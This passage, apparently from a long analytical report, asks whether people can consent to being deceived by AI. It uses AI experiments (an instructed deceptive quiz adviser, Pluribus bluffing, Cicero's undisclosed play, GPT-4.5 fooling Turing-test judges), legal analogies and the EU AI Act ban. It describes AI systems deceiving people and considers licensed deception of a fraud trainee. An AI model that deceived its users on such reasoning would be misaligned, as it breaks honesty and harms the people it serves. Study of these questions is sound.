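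These results therefore don't show how often an AI would deceive people who had knowingly agreed to it, and the quiz shows why that rate could be very different. Claude argued for right and wrong answers about equally often, so its partners' average accuracy was about 69%, slightly below the 70% that people achieved alone. Anyone who knew this could have avoided the harm by ignoring Claude. The trainee can't protect herself that way, because most of the messages from her bank will be genuine and some will need an answer.

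Knowing consent could also make people easier to deceive. Those who volunteer may be unusually sure of themselves, or may treat the messages as a game and take less care. To test this, researchers could repeat the quiz and tell half of the participants exactly what the AI had been instructed to do. They would need to measure accuracy both when the AI lies and when it is honest, because suspicion can lead people to reject good advice. If the warning raised accuracy from 55% to 65% when the AI was lying, but lowered it from 82% to 72% when the AI was honest, people would be harder to deceive but no better at the quiz overall.

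## Bluffing games against machines that play better

People who play bluffing games understand what they are agreeing to far better than most of those participants did. They also knowingly play opponents who bluff better than they do, now including machines. Few people would say that a poker program wrongs the players it bluffs. If these players' consent is valid despite the gap in ability, then unequal ability alone does not seem to invalidate consent.

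### Poker against Pluribus

In Texas hold'em, the most popular form of poker, each player has two cards that nobody else can see and shares up to five others with the table. Players bet in up to four rounds, and anyone who won't match a bet must fold, losing what she has already put in. A player bluffs by betting on a weak hand as if it were strong, hoping the others will fold.

*Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) describes Pluribus, the first program to beat leading professionals at six-player poker. It learned by playing copies of itself for eight days, starting with random moves and using no records of human games. Carnegie Mellon University, which created Pluribus with Facebook, published a clip of it beating professionals with an enormous bluff.

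A good player has to bluff at the right rate. According to Facebook's *Pluribus first AI to beat pros in 6-player poker* (2019), opponents of someone who never bluffs know to fold whenever she bets heavily, and someone who always bluffs is too predictable. In a simplified case, the pot holds £10, the program bets another £10, and its opponent's hand beats a bluff but loses to a strong hand. She can pay £10 to call the bet, and she wins £20 if the program is bluffing. If the chance of a bluff is q:

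expected gain from calling = q × £20 − (1 − q) × £10

When q is 1/3, the expected gain from calling is zero, so she does equally well by calling or folding. The program could announce that a third of its bets are bluffs, and she would gain nothing from knowing it. This kind of bluffing easily passes the publicity test that Korsgaard takes from Kant. She can also gauge her risk accurately, even though she can't tell which bets are bluffs.

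Real six-player poker is too complicated for such a neat answer, and Brown and Sandholm don't claim that Pluribus plays perfectly. Before it bets, Pluribus calculates what it would do with every hand it could hold, and balances those choices so that its bets reveal little about its cards. It does not study its opponents or adapt to their habits.

Pluribus therefore wins by being hard to read, and has no special ability to read people. An assistant with years of someone's correspondence has an advantage that Pluribus lacks, so people's willingness to play poker programs is weaker evidence about consent to being deceived by an AI that models them individually.

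### What the professionals lost

Over 10,000 hands of poker against five professionals at a time, Pluribus won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand. The big blind is a compulsory bet that one player makes at the start of each hand. If it is £1, Pluribus won 4.8p a hand, or £48 over 1,000 hands. This was its total gain from all five opponents, so each of them lost only about a fifth of that on average.

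In a second experiment, two professionals each played 5,000 hands alone against five copies of Pluribus. Facebook later added the results of a third player, Linus Loeliger, whom many consider the best in the world at this form of poker.

| Who lost | Average loss per hand | Average loss over 1,000 hands |
|---|---|---|
| Five professionals together, against one Pluribus | 4.8p | £48 |
| Each of those five | about 1p | about £10 |
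| One professional against five copies (two players tested) | 3.2p | £32 |
| One professional against five copies (three players tested) | 2.3p | £23 |

These averages are uncertain. The first has a standard error of 25 thousandths, so the usual 95% interval would run from about −1 to 97 thousandths. Brown and Sandholm tested only whether Pluribus was winning, and calculated that if it were not, a result this good would occur by chance about 3% of the time. Loeliger lost so little that he may have been as good as the machine. An amateur would presumably lose more than any of these players.

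The averages also leave out most of the luck, because the researchers adjusted for it. Facebook says the adjustment cut the number of hands they needed by a factor of about ten. A rough calculation from the reported errors suggests that luck would typically move an unadjusted result over 1,000 hands by £150 in either direction. A player who loses £32 on average would still finish ahead about four times in ten, so she could play for weeks without learning from her results that she was outmatched. And when she folds to a bluff, she usually never sees the cards, so deception hides her errors in poker too, as the fourth premise of the argument says.

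However, she can lose far more than the average on a single hand. Everyone in the experiments started each hand with chips worth 100 big blinds. With a £1 big blind, the most anyone could lose on a hand was £100, about 3,000 times the average loss of 3.2p. In an ordinary game, the money a player brings to the table caps her losses, unless she keeps buying more chips.

The professionals in the main experiment did not risk their own money. The researchers guaranteed them at least $0.40 a hand and paid up to $1.60 if they played well. Several of the players later praised Pluribus, but that shows little about how someone would feel after losing her own money to it.

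### Diplomacy against Cicero

Poker players deceive one another mostly through bets, but players of the board game Diplomacy do it by talking. Seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe. They negotiate privately in pairs before each turn, then all reveal their moves at once. They usually need allies to make progress, but no promise is binding and betrayal is common.

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) reports the results of Cicero, an AI developed at Meta, in 40 games of an online league. Cicero's average score was 25.8%, while its 82 human opponents averaged 12.4%. Equal players in a seven-player game would each average about 14.3%, so Cicero gained a little under two percentage points from each opponent in an average game.

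One part of Cicero chose its moves for the turn, and a language model wrote messages to fit them. Bakhtin and colleagues describe Cicero as "largely honest and helpful" to the players it talked to, although it could change its plans after sending a message and held back messages that would have damaged its position, for example by revealing an attack. Because Cicero did not win through brilliant lying, its success is poor evidence about people who consent to play a machine that lies better than they do.

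The clearest false belief among Cicero's opponents was that they were playing only against people. The website said it took part in AI research and that some game modes included AI players, but nobody told the players that Cicero was in their game. *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022) explains that the researchers wanted to see whether Cicero could pass as human, and expected players who knew about it to treat it differently. In their earlier experiments without conversation, several players said they had tried to identify the AI to attack it. After the research ended, the team told everyone who had played against Cicero and asked permission to publish their conversations.

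By joining a game of Diplomacy, these players accepted that opponents could lie about their plans, but the rules don't specify whether opponents are human. Although the website's notice is weak evidence that the players also accepted machine opponents, its mention of AI in "certain game modes" may have led them to think the other modes had none. The reason for not telling players about the AI also counts against the researchers, because it shows that they thought the information would matter to the players.

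However, it may have mattered only to how people played. Wendler's test for research is whether the truth would have put people off taking part, and many players might have joined anyway. Players in an anonymous league already accept that they may face a champion or a child, and they risked only two hours and some points. If Cicero's presence wronged them, the wrong was minor. The researchers could have avoided it by announcing that an AI would join some league games over the next two months, without saying which. Players would probably have tried to spot it, making the results harder to interpret, but they would have consented to the chance of playing against an AI.

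### Judges who knew one partner was a machine

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) describes a game played by 284 people, based on Alan Turing's proposal for testing whether a machine can pass as human. A judge exchanged typed messages with a person and an AI at the same time for up to five minutes, then said which one was human. The judges knew that one of the two was an AI, and the AI's task was to make them choose wrongly.

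When GPT-4.5 was told to act like a shy 19-year-old who used internet slang, judges picked it as the human 73% of the time, so they did worse than random guessing. Without the persona, it fooled them 36% of the time. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, fooled them 23% of the time, so judges could usually recognise a weak impostor.

This is direct evidence that an AI can deceive people even when they know exactly what the lie will be about. But the skill is narrow, and an AI that can pass as human for five minutes may be no better at getting someone to believe a fake bank warning.

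Jones and Bergen also asked participants to estimate how accurate they had been. Students who thought they had done better generally had, but this was not true of participants recruited online. Participants who knew a lot about language models or often used chatbots were not consistently more accurate. Many judges therefore seem to have had little idea how easily the AI would fool them.

Yet it would be strange to say that the AI wronged the players. They had agreed to this particular deception, and they lost nothing when their forecast proved wrong. If consent always required a fair forecast, theirs would have been invalid. The argument from unequal ability avoids this conclusion only because it accepts a limit on the loss in place of a forecast.

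### When nobody presumes that people are telling the truth

The philosopher Seana Shiffrin offers another explanation of why such games are acceptable. Her book *Speech Matters* argues that lying is wrong because it undermines people's ability to rely on what others tell them, whether or not a particular lie deceives anyone. But in some situations there is a good reason to lift the usual presumption that people speak truthfully. She calls these "justified suspended contexts".

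Shiffrin (2019), in *Lying, Reciprocity, and Free Speech*, gives hospitality as an example. A nervous host who asks about the dinner mainly wants reassurance, and both sides understand that the first polite reply may not be the guest's considered opinion. A harder case is the murderer who comes to the door and asks where his victim is hiding. A truthful answer would help him commit the crime, so he can't expect one. But Shiffrin lifts the presumption of truthfulness only for that question, and she would not allow someone to trick the murderer by pretending to be his accomplice.

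Bluffing games seem to fit this account well. A poker bet doesn't assert anything, so there is hardly any presumption of truthfulness to lift. Diplomacy players do make assertions and promises, but the game would be pointless if they had to mean them all. The game's purpose is the reason for lifting the presumption, and it doesn't depend on the players' skill. A beginner who loses to a champion can't fairly complain about the champion's bluffs, and on this account the same is true if the champion is a machine.

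Two of Shiffrin's critics, Kate Greasley and Christopher Mills, ask how sharp the boundaries of such contexts are. She replies that we can know a boundary exists without knowing exactly where it falls, and that people can usually settle doubts by asking what a conversation is for. This works less well with an AI that has permission to lie, because a player who asks "Are we still playing?" can't rely on its answer. The game needs some questions that the AI must answer truthfully, or a person outside the game who can answer them. A highly persuasive AI may therefore threaten the boundaries of the game more than the consent to what happens inside it, since it could convince a player that the game was over and keep bluffing.

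Shiffrin's view is also stricter than Wendler's in one respect. According to *Speech Matters*, Simpson's (2015) review of her book, she denies that psychology experiments are justified suspended contexts, because universities should stand for the shared pursuit of knowledge. On her view, it isn't enough that lying is useful and that volunteers would agree to it. Like the earlier point about a patient's own doctor, her reasoning could count against using the fraud trainee's everyday assistant.

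Simpson objects that Shiffrin's view of lying is too "all-or-nothing". People remain in genuine relationships with others who have deceived them, and communities recover from far worse things than lies. He suggests that we always have a reason to be sincere, but that stronger reasons can override it in an emergency. Evidence that trust survives lies would not refute Shiffrin, because her argument is about whether the liar's motive is compatible with rational trust, and she says it does not depend on predicting the damage. Simpson's view is more flexible, but it does not clearly help the fraud trainee either. A month of training is hardly an emergency, so the case for deceiving her still depends on what she has agreed to.

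### Changing one feature at a time

Four features of these games might explain why consent holds: losses are capped, players know what the deception will be about, they know when it will end, and everyone is allowed to bluff. To see which of these matter, imagine a woman who plays poker against a machine until eleven o'clock. The big blind is £1, she has brought £100, and both sides may bluff about their cards. Her consent seems valid even if the machine is far better than she is.

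Suppose first that the machine keeps bluffing after the game. The next morning it offers to go over the hands with her, and misdescribes its own cards so that she will play worse next week. The lie is still about poker and she has lost no more money, but she took the offer as sincere because the game was over, and she had not agreed to be deceived after that. If she knows when the game ends, she knows when she can start believing the machine again. The machine's skill doesn't matter here, because a clumsy lie would also fall outside her consent.

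In another version, the game again ends at eleven, but the machine may lie about anything while they play. In the middle of a hand, it tells her that her daughter's school has been trying to reach her. She rushes from the table and gives up the £20 she has bet. That loss is within her £100 limit, but the limit doesn't protect her from the fright. She had agreed to false beliefs about cards, which she could prepare for and which don't matter to her outside the game. The fraud trainee's agreement is riskier in this respect, because a fake bank alert and an invented cousin concern different parts of the trainee's life.

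Equal permission to bluff seems less important. If only the machine may bluff, the woman will probably lose her £100 sooner, but she can still agree to play. The audience at a magic show accepts a similar arrangement. The judges in Jones and Bergen's experiment didn't need to deceive the AI, and that doesn't seem to weaken their consent. Equal permission doesn't make the contest equal either, since it helps little if the player bluffs badly. Its main benefit may be that a player planning her own bluffs is unlikely to forget that her opponent may be bluffing too.

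The hardest case has no table limit. Suppose the woman can keep buying chips on credit, and the big blind rises to £50. If she plays as well as the two professionals who lost 3.2p a hand, she now loses £1.60 a hand on average, or £1,600 over 1,000 hands. Luck would typically move that result by about £7,500 in either direction. She needs a good forecast before she agrees to this, and she can't get one from her own results. According to the argument from unequal ability, her consent fails in this case.

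Some people will disagree, because gamblers do lose fortunes to better players, and many of us would say the winners did nothing wrong. The large sum a player brings to the table limits her losses, even if it is everything she owns. So a limit protects her only if she can afford to lose that amount.

One answer is to separate the bluffs from the offer to play. The bluffs may wrong nobody, but the company running the machine wrongs the woman by offering her unlimited stakes without telling her how much people like her usually lose. Millum and Bromwich's duty of disclosure supports this answer. If the company tells her and she keeps playing because she thinks she is better than most people, the company has met that duty, but the argument from unequal ability still counts her consent as invalid. People who think competent adults may gamble whatever they like will reject that argument in this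 case, and the games with small stakes don't settle who is right.

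## Where the law refuses to accept a person's agreement

Courts and regulators usually hold competent adults to bad bargains, even reckless ones. When they refuse, they must give a reason, and only some of those reasons concern one side being more capable than the other. A Delaware case about two investment firms, an English case about wives who guaranteed their husbands' debts, and a European ban on a type of bet show how much the reasons vary.

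### Contracts that excuse lying

In 2005, the investment firm ABRY Partners bought the magazine and book publisher F&W Publications for $500 million from a company owned by another investment firm, Providence Equity Partners. ABRY had offered about ten times the publisher's yearly earnings, so each extra $1 million of reported earnings could add $10 million to the price. After the sale, ABRY alleged that the publisher's managers had worked with Providence to inflate the earnings, for example by adding a week to the quarter at a British subsidiary to include more revenue. ABRY said the business was worth about $400 million and asked the court to undo the sale.

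Two promises in the contract stood in ABRY's way. ABRY had promised that it was relying only on statements in the contract, not on anything the seller had told it elsewhere. It had also agreed that its only remedy for a false statement in the contract would be compensation of up to $20 million. If ABRY's figures were right, it had lost $100 million and would have to bear $80 million of that itself. Unlike a cap on the buyer's losses, this limit restricted only what the seller would pay.

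In *Abry Partners V, L.P. v. F & W Acquisition LLC* (Strine, 2006), Delaware's Court of Chancery upheld the first promise. A buyer who says in writing that it relied on nothing outside the contract, and later sues over an outside statement, has to prove that its own written statement was also a lie. Upholding such promises also spares courts from working out who said what in a meeting. But the promise must be explicit, and a standard clause saying that the contract is the entire agreement isn't enough.

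The court enforced the second promise only in part. The $20 million limit bound ABRY if the false statements were innocent, careless or reckless, or if the publisher's managers had lied without the seller's knowledge. But if the seller itself had lied about a fact in the contract, or had known that the publisher's statements in the contract were false, ABRY could have the sale undone or claim full compensation.

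One of Strine's reasons was moral, since he thought the law's policy against fraud rested largely on a consensus that "lying is wrong". He also struggled to find a sound economic reason for stopping a buyer from undoing a sale that the seller had obtained by lying. Firms can sensibly bargain over how carefully a seller must check its facts, with the buyer paying less if the seller checks little, but Strine thought it much less legitimate to bargain over a seller's freedom to lie. The parties settled on confidential terms after the ruling, so no court decided whether anyone had lied, according to Seitz Ross' *Abry Partners V, L.P. v. F&W Acquisition LLC*, a summary by the buyer's lawyers.

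English law also stops people from excluding liability for their own fraud, but it is less clear about fraud by someone acting for them. Chase Manhattan had lent money to make films, and insurers including HIH had agreed to pay if the films earned too little to repay the loans. The films earned too little, but HIH refused to pay. It alleged that the broker who arranged the insurance had misled it, partly by not disclosing a report. According to E-Law Resources' *HIH Casualty and General Insurance Ltd v Chase Manhattan Bank*, the report suggested the films were unlikely to make a profit. Chase replied that a clause in the policy protected it from the consequences of anything the broker said or left out. vLex's *HIH Casualty and General Insurance Ltd v Chase Manhattan Bank* shows that the courts answered the legal questions on assumed facts, so nobody had proved fraud here either.

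CMS's *film finance the legal issues* reports that Rix, in the Court of Appeal, thought a party could exclude liability for its broker's fraud if the clause was clear enough and the other side had been properly warned how far it went. The case went on to the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court. Neyers's (2003) note on the judgment, *New HL Case*, says that Lords Bingham, Steyn and Hoffmann thought such an exclusion might be possible, but that the words "no liability of any nature" had not achieved it. Lord Hobhouse thought it was impossible. On the majority's approach, a customer who accepts an AI company's general disclaimer of liability has not agreed to bear the losses caused by its system's lies.

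Unequal ability explains neither decision. ABRY and Providence were both experienced investors who could have walked away, and the film dispute was between a bank and insurers. Strine notes that earlier Delaware decisions against excusing fraud had mainly protected people with little experience or bargaining power who had signed standard forms. He applied the bar even though neither firm needed that protection. He treated the experience of ABRY, the buyer, as a reason to hold it to the risks it had knowingly accepted, but not as a reason to let it give up its remedies for a deliberate lie in the contract.

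This need not rule out the fraud trainee's arrangement, even though she agrees to deliberate lies. The alleged lies in ABRY's case were about facts the firm had relied on in deciding to buy. The equivalent for the trainee would be a lie about the exercise itself, such as a false success rate or a false claim that her bank will enforce the £10 limit. A fake bank warning is part of what she asked for. Strine also mentions that negotiators often expect each other to lie about the best price they would accept, so a deal can involve expected bluffs and still depend on certain facts being true.

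The trainee's agreement could be modeled on ABRY's first promise. The company would list the facts she can rely on, including the success rate, the limit and the end date, and she would agree not to rely on the kinds of message it describes. This would protect her less than it protected ABRY, because an investment firm can have its accountants examine the business and insist that anything important goes into the contract. The trainee has to keep relying on her real bank's messages all month, but the fakes look the same.

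The comparison with AI is weakest on who is lying. A company that instructs its system to send fake bank warnings knows about them. But the system might also tell the trainee, without being instructed to, that she can no longer withdraw. The company could say that it didn't know, just as Providence could avoid further liability for lies by the publisher's managers if it hadn't known about them. Strine allowed that partly because the buyer could still hold the publisher and its managers responsible. Nobody can sue an AI system, so if the company isn't responsible for the lie, the trainee may have no one to sue.

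### Wives who guaranteed their husbands' debts

A person can also understand an agreement and sign it only because of someone else's influence over her. In *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge (AP)*, Bingham, Nicholls and colleagues (2001) decided eight appeals about wives who had offered their share of the family home as security for their husbands' business debts. In seven of them, the bank tried to enforce the security, and the wife said her husband had obtained her signature through undue influence. In law, influence is undue when someone has misused it, so that the other person's consent isn't a fair expression of her free will. In the eighth appeal, a wife sued the solicitor who had advised her.

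Undue influence can involve threats, but it needs no pressure at all. A wife may leave the family's finances to her husband, who then makes a choice that suits him and not her. Since this is hard to prove directly, a court will normally infer it if she proves two things:

1. She trusted him with her financial affairs, or he had gained some other ascendancy over her.
2. The transaction calls for an explanation, because people's ordinary motives don't readily account for it.

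It is then up to the husband to produce evidence that he did not abuse his position. If he can't, she wins.

In some relationships, such as parent and child, solicitor and client, and doctor and patient, the law always presumes the influence in the first step and allows no evidence against it. Marriage is not one of them, so a wife has to prove that she placed her trust in her husband. Without the second step, a court would have to suspect every birthday present from a child to a parent. But that step also defeats many wives' claims. Bingham and colleagues thought that a wife's guarantee of her husband's debts would not ordinarily call for an explanation, because the family may live on what his business earns.

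A bank cannot know what a couple said to each other at home, so the judges gave banks a simple rule. Whenever a wife offers to guarantee her husband's debts, the bank must take steps to protect her, even if nothing seems wrong. The same applies to a husband who guarantees his wife's debts, and to unmarried couples if the bank knows about the relationship. An earlier court had applied the idea to a junior employee who gave an unlimited guarantee of her employer's overdraft.

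For later guarantees, the bank can protect itself by making sure the wife gets independent legal advice. It must write to her directly, ask her to choose a solicitor, and explain that the advice is meant to stop her disputing the guarantee later. It must also tell the solicitor how much the husband owes and the terms of the new loan. The solicitor then meets the wife without her husband and explains in plain language that she could lose her home or go bankrupt. They discuss how much she would be liable for and whether the couple could repay the debt in some other way. The solicitor must also tell her that the decision is hers alone. Before confirming to the bank that she has been advised, the solicitor needs her permission.

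Once it has that confirmation, the bank can usually enforce the guarantee even if the advice was poor, and the wife's remedy is to sue the solicitor. The solicitor cannot veto a bad deal. The judges said that a wife may make a financially unwise choice for her own reasons, and that a solicitor should refuse to act only if it is glaringly obvious that someone is grievously wronging her.

Advice of this kind is better at correcting false beliefs than at freeing someone from another person's influence. Lord Bingham expected it to remove nearly all the risk that a husband had misled his wife about the facts, but only to reduce the risk that he had coerced her. To save money, the judges let the husband's solicitor advise her too, provided there was no conflict of interest. The wives' lawyers had called the existing system a charade, and the judges found the quality of some of the advice disturbing.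 They allowed the appeals in four of the seven wives' cases and dismissed the other three, including Mrs Etridge's. The decision is still one of the most prominent on the subject, according to Hill's *Undue Influence* (2025).

Undue influence is closer than fraud to the argument from unequal ability, but it mainly concerns trust, not skill. A husband who argues badly may have great influence over his wife, whereas brilliance alone doesn't give a salesman undue influence over a stranger. The trainee's everyday assistant might meet the first requirement if she relies on it to manage her money, but a more persuasive system that she had never used probably would not. That is another reason for a separate system to send the fake messages. However, the law has so far dealt with influence between people, and a court would have to decide whether the assistant's influence belonged to the company behind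 it.

The second requirement works somewhat like a loss cap. A month of fake messages with no more than £10 at stake calls for little explanation, much like a birthday present. But if the trainee had given the company unlimited access to her savings, a court would want an explanation.

Shifting the burden of proof also helps someone who did not notice how she was influenced, since she would struggle to prove it later. The company could often explain what happened better than a husband could, because its system's messages leave a record. That record would not necessarily show why the AI chose those words.

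The trainee could benefit from independent advice too, but her situation differs from the wife's in two ways. The wife's solicitor explains a loan, and the bank can supply its terms. The trainee's adviser would need to know how often the system deceives people like her, and perhaps nobody has measured that. The wife also gets her advice before making one decision, whereas the trainee would face new deceptions for a month after getting hers. Understanding the agreement at the start would not help her much with deceptions weeks later.

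The solicitor has to discuss how much the wife could lose, but doesn't have to estimate the chance that her husband's business will fail. This is closer to Millum and Bromwich's duty to disclose than to a requirement that she form a roughly correct forecast. It also suggests that knowing how much she could lose can be enough for a person's agreement to bind her, even if she could lose her home. The argument from unequal ability is stricter, since it requires a limit on the loss if she has no fair forecast.

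### A bet that firms may not sell to the public

A binary option is a bet on whether a price will be above or below a certain level at a certain time. It pays a fixed amount if the customer is right and usually nothing if she is wrong. From July 2018, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's financial markets regulator, banned firms from marketing or selling binary options to retail customers (roughly, ordinary members of the public). ESMA could impose the ban for only three months at a time, so it kept renewing it while national regulators introduced their own. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) made its ban permanent in April 2019.

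Suppose a customer stakes £10 on the price of gold being higher in five minutes. If she is right, she gets back her stake plus £8. If she is wrong, she loses the £10. With a 50% chance of being right:

expected result = 0.5 × £8 − 0.5 × £10 = −£1

She would have to be right about 56% of the time to break even. To judge whether the bet is fair, she needs to know how likely the price is to end up on her side of the line, which depends on how much gold prices move from minute to minute. The firm sets the payout and can use pricing models that she doesn't have. She will need many bets to learn from her own results that the odds are against her, because with these figures she would have about a 38% chance of being ahead after ten bets and about a 14% chance after 100.

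ESMA objected to binary options because they were complex and had a built-in negative expected return. It also pointed to a conflict of interest, because the firm selling a binary option typically gains what the customer loses. The FCA described binary options as gambling products dressed up as financial instruments. Roulette players also lose on average, but the odds of roulette are easy to work out and nobody sells it as an investment, which helps explain why regulators banned binary options while roulette remained legal.

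ESMA's evidence came from national regulators, which had found that retail customers consistently lost money on binary options. The FCA estimated that its own ban could save retail customers up to £17 million a year. A better-known figure, that between 74% and 89% of retail accounts lose money, is for contracts for difference. These are also bets on prices, but the gain or loss grows with the size of the price movement, and customers can lose much more than they put down. ESMA restricted these contracts instead of banning them, partly by capping retail customers' losses at the money in their trading accounts.

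Binary options are therefore a problem for anyone who thinks a loss cap always makes consent valid. The buyer of an ordinary binary option can never lose more than her stake, yet ESMA banned binary options and let firms keep selling the other product, which had a larger possible loss on each bet. Part of the explanation is that customers can place many bets in a day, so a limit on each one does little to limit the total. From October 2018, ESMA exempted options that would always pay back at least what the customer had paid. But it could also have set a low limit on how much each customer could lose in a month, and the argument from unequal ability gives no reason to forbid sales within a limit the customer can afford. Someone who values freedom of choice could reasonably say that the ban went too far.

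Professional customers could still buy binary options. EU rules presume that they have the knowledge and experience to make their own decisions and properly assess the risks. An ordinary customer can be treated as a professional only if she satisfies the firm that she has enough expertise and meets two of three conditions: frequent large trades over the past year, investments of more than €500,000, and at least a year in a relevant job in finance. Signing a form saying that she understands is not enough. Someone who is rich and trades often can meet two of the conditions without ever having worked in finance, so the conditions are an imperfect test of whether a customer can value what she is buying.

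### Which reason depends on unequal ability

| Reason for refusing the agreement | Does it protect experts? | What could make the agreement binding? |
|---|---|---|
| The seller lied about facts in the contract | Yes | Nothing, so far as it limits the buyer's remedy |
| Someone abused a relationship of influence | Yes, if they were under that influence | Evidence that she decided freely, which may include independent advice |
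| Ordinary buyers could not value the product | No | Qualifying as a professional |

The ban on binary options is the strongest legal support for the argument from unequal ability. It rests partly on the premise that people should be free to take a risk only if they can assess it, and it exempts those presumed able to do so. The other two reasons could apply even if both sides were equally skilled. They still matter to the trainee, because an AI company could lie to her about the exercise or exploit the trust she has built up in her assistant.

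Even the support from binary options is limited. One of the regulators' main objections was that firms profited from their customers' losses. That objection would not apply if the company running the trainee's course charged her a fixed fee and gained nothing when she fell for a fake message. A company whose AI deceived people into spending more would be much closer to the firms that ESMA restrained.

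The professional exemption is also hard to copy for AI deception. A trader can learn to price a binary option, and a regulator can ask about her experience. Nobody has identified a similar group who can reliably judge how easily an AI would deceive them. In the experiments with the AI adviser, expertise in a subject did not make people harder to persuade about it. An expert could still forecast her risk well if she knew she was easy to fool. A fair exemption would have to test people's forecasts against what happened to them, as the larger version of the bank study would.

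The regulators also had records from real customers' accounts before they acted. The evidence so far on AI systems that deceive people with their agreement comes from short experiments with small stakes, and most of the participants had not knowingly agreed to the deception. These experiments may justify caution about offering such a service, but they are much weaker evidence of harm than ESMA had when it banned binary options.

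## What European law and AI developers already forbid

The European Union waited for years of customer records before it banned binary options, but it banned some kinds of AI deception without waiting for similar records. Article 5(1)(a) of its 2024 AI Act prohibits certain deceptive and manipulative practices. Consent is not one of the conditions, and whether the ban applies depends far more on the harm a deception is likely to do than on what the person agreed to.

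### The conditions of the European ban

According to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025), the ban applies only if all four of these conditions hold:

1. Someone places an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
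3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that people take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The changed behaviour causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

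The guidelines define a deceptive technique as one that presents false or misleading information with the aim or effect of deceiving people and influencing what they do. This is broader than the definition in this report, which requires someone to intend the false belief. The ban could therefore apply to a system that learned to deceive during training because deception improved its results. That partly closes a gap in the Delaware approach to fraud, under which a company might escape liability for lies it didn't know about. A company would have a better defence if its system had made a factual mistake, and the company had warned users about such mistakes and taken steps to reduce them. However, a fine would not give the fraud trainee her money back.

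Warning people does not necessarily make a deceptive technique lawful. Recital 29, an explanatory passage before the Act's articles, extends the ban to techniques that people know about but cannot resist or "can still be deceived" by. The experiments with warned voters and shoppers suggest that such cases are common, at least for persuasion. The recital comes close to the argument from unequal ability, since under it knowing about an attempt may not be enough protection, but it doesn't require the AI to be better at persuading than a person.

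The guidelines also state that, to make an informed decision, someone must understand her options, the risks and benefits of each, and how the AI system might affect her behaviour. This resembles gauging the risk, though the guidelines don't require a roughly correct estimate of her chance of being deceived.

Regulators normally ask how a technique would affect the average member of the group it targets. If a system tailors its manipulation to one person, they can consider its effect on that person instead. So a company that gave its system years of the trainee's correspondence could not rely only on evidence that most customers would have seen through the messages.

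### The fraud trainee's month under the ban

A company that sells the month of fraud training in the EU meets the first condition by supplying the system. The woman isn't responsible under the Act for how she uses it, because the Act's duties on users don't cover personal, non-professional activity. The second condition is also easy to meet, since the fake bank warnings are meant to deceive her.

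If she pays a £10 fee because she believes her bank has asked for it, the third condition probably holds too. Even if her decision to join the course was well informed, that doesn't make the later payment an informed decision, because she was mistaken about who was asking for the money.

The course should still escape the ban, because losing £10 isn't significant harm. The European Commission's guidelines include a very similar example, in which AI systems used for security training may imitate phishing (fake messages meant to obtain money or passwords) and may exploit people's biases without their awareness. These systems stay outside the ban because the distortion is temporary and serves a beneficial purpose without causing significant harm. The example doesn't mention consent, so the same reasoning seems to cover employees who never agreed to the exercise.

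Changing the terms of the course changes the likely result. These are readings of the guidelines, and a court might disagree with them.

| Terms of the month | Does Article 5(1)(a) forbid it? |
|---|---|
| Her bank limits the total loss to £10 | Probably not |
| She could lose her savings | Probably |
| She could lose her savings, but the company tells her how often the system succeeds | Probably |
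| Her bank limits the loss to £10, but the system tells her lasting lies about her sister | Possibly |

Telling her the success rate would count in the company's favour, because the guidelines recommend disclosing what a system can do. But she still couldn't tell which message was fake when she sent the money. The ban is stricter in this respect than the argument from unequal ability, under which a fair forecast can replace a limit on the loss. It is more lenient in another respect, because it doesn't forbid deceiving someone without her consent if she loses only £10. That deception can still wrong her, and other laws may apply.

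Psychological harm is harder to assess than a loss of money. The guidelines say it may build up slowly and go unnoticed at first, and they typically treat long-lasting or irreversible harm as significant. A suspicion that disappears after the debriefing probably wouldn't qualify, but a permanent break between the trainee and her sister might. Harm to other people also counts under the ban, and although the trainee can accept risks to herself, she can't accept them on her sister's behalf.

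Under the guidelines, the effect on each individual must be significant, though the number of people affected also matters. If 100,000 trainees each lose £10, the £1 million total does not by itself make their losses significant.

Serious harm that is unlikely for any one trainee can be almost certain to happen to someone among thousands of customers. The guidelines set no percentage at which harm becomes "reasonably likely". Their test is whether the company could reasonably have foreseen the harm and took appropriate steps to prevent it.

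### Where consent makes a difference

The guidelines do discuss consent when they distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which the ban does not cover. Lawful persuasion has open aims, uses accurate information and leaves people free to choose. It is therefore narrower than persuasion as this report defines it, which can be dishonest.

In one example that comes close to second-order consent, an AI system uses subliminal cues to help people learn a foreign language faster. The European Commission considers this acceptable if the system is open about how it works and users make a free and informed choice to take part. They agree to the kind of influence without noticing each instance of it. If the same reasoning applied to lies, the trainee's consent might put her course outside the ban without anyone having to consider harm.

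But the two cases differ in a way Korsgaard would think important. The language company could give learners a complete list of the hidden cues without making the lesson dishonest or pointless. If the fraud company told the trainee which messages were fake, it could no longer deceive her with them. The language example therefore only weakly supports the idea that consent makes deception lawful under the Act.

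Recital 29 also allows for some medical treatment. According to the guidelines, a psychologist may use subliminal AI techniques to treat a mental illness if the treatment follows the law and medical standards, including the requirement of explicit consent. The patient must consent, but the profession's standards also have to allow the treatment. No comparable profession sets standards for fraud trainers.

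A newer ban gives consent a much larger role. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) prohibits AI systems from generating realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". The ban takes effect on 2 December 2026, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. The regulation also prohibits systems that generate child sexual abuse material, regardless of consent.

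The trainee's permission would probably fail this standard of consent because it isn't specific. The trainee can't know what the lies will be, whereas someone agreeing to an image can know exactly what it will show. European lawmakers made consent decisive in the new wording but added nothing similar to Article 5(1)(a). That is weak evidence of what they think about deception that people agree to, since they were responding to apps that produce fake nude images.

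### Enforcement has barely begun

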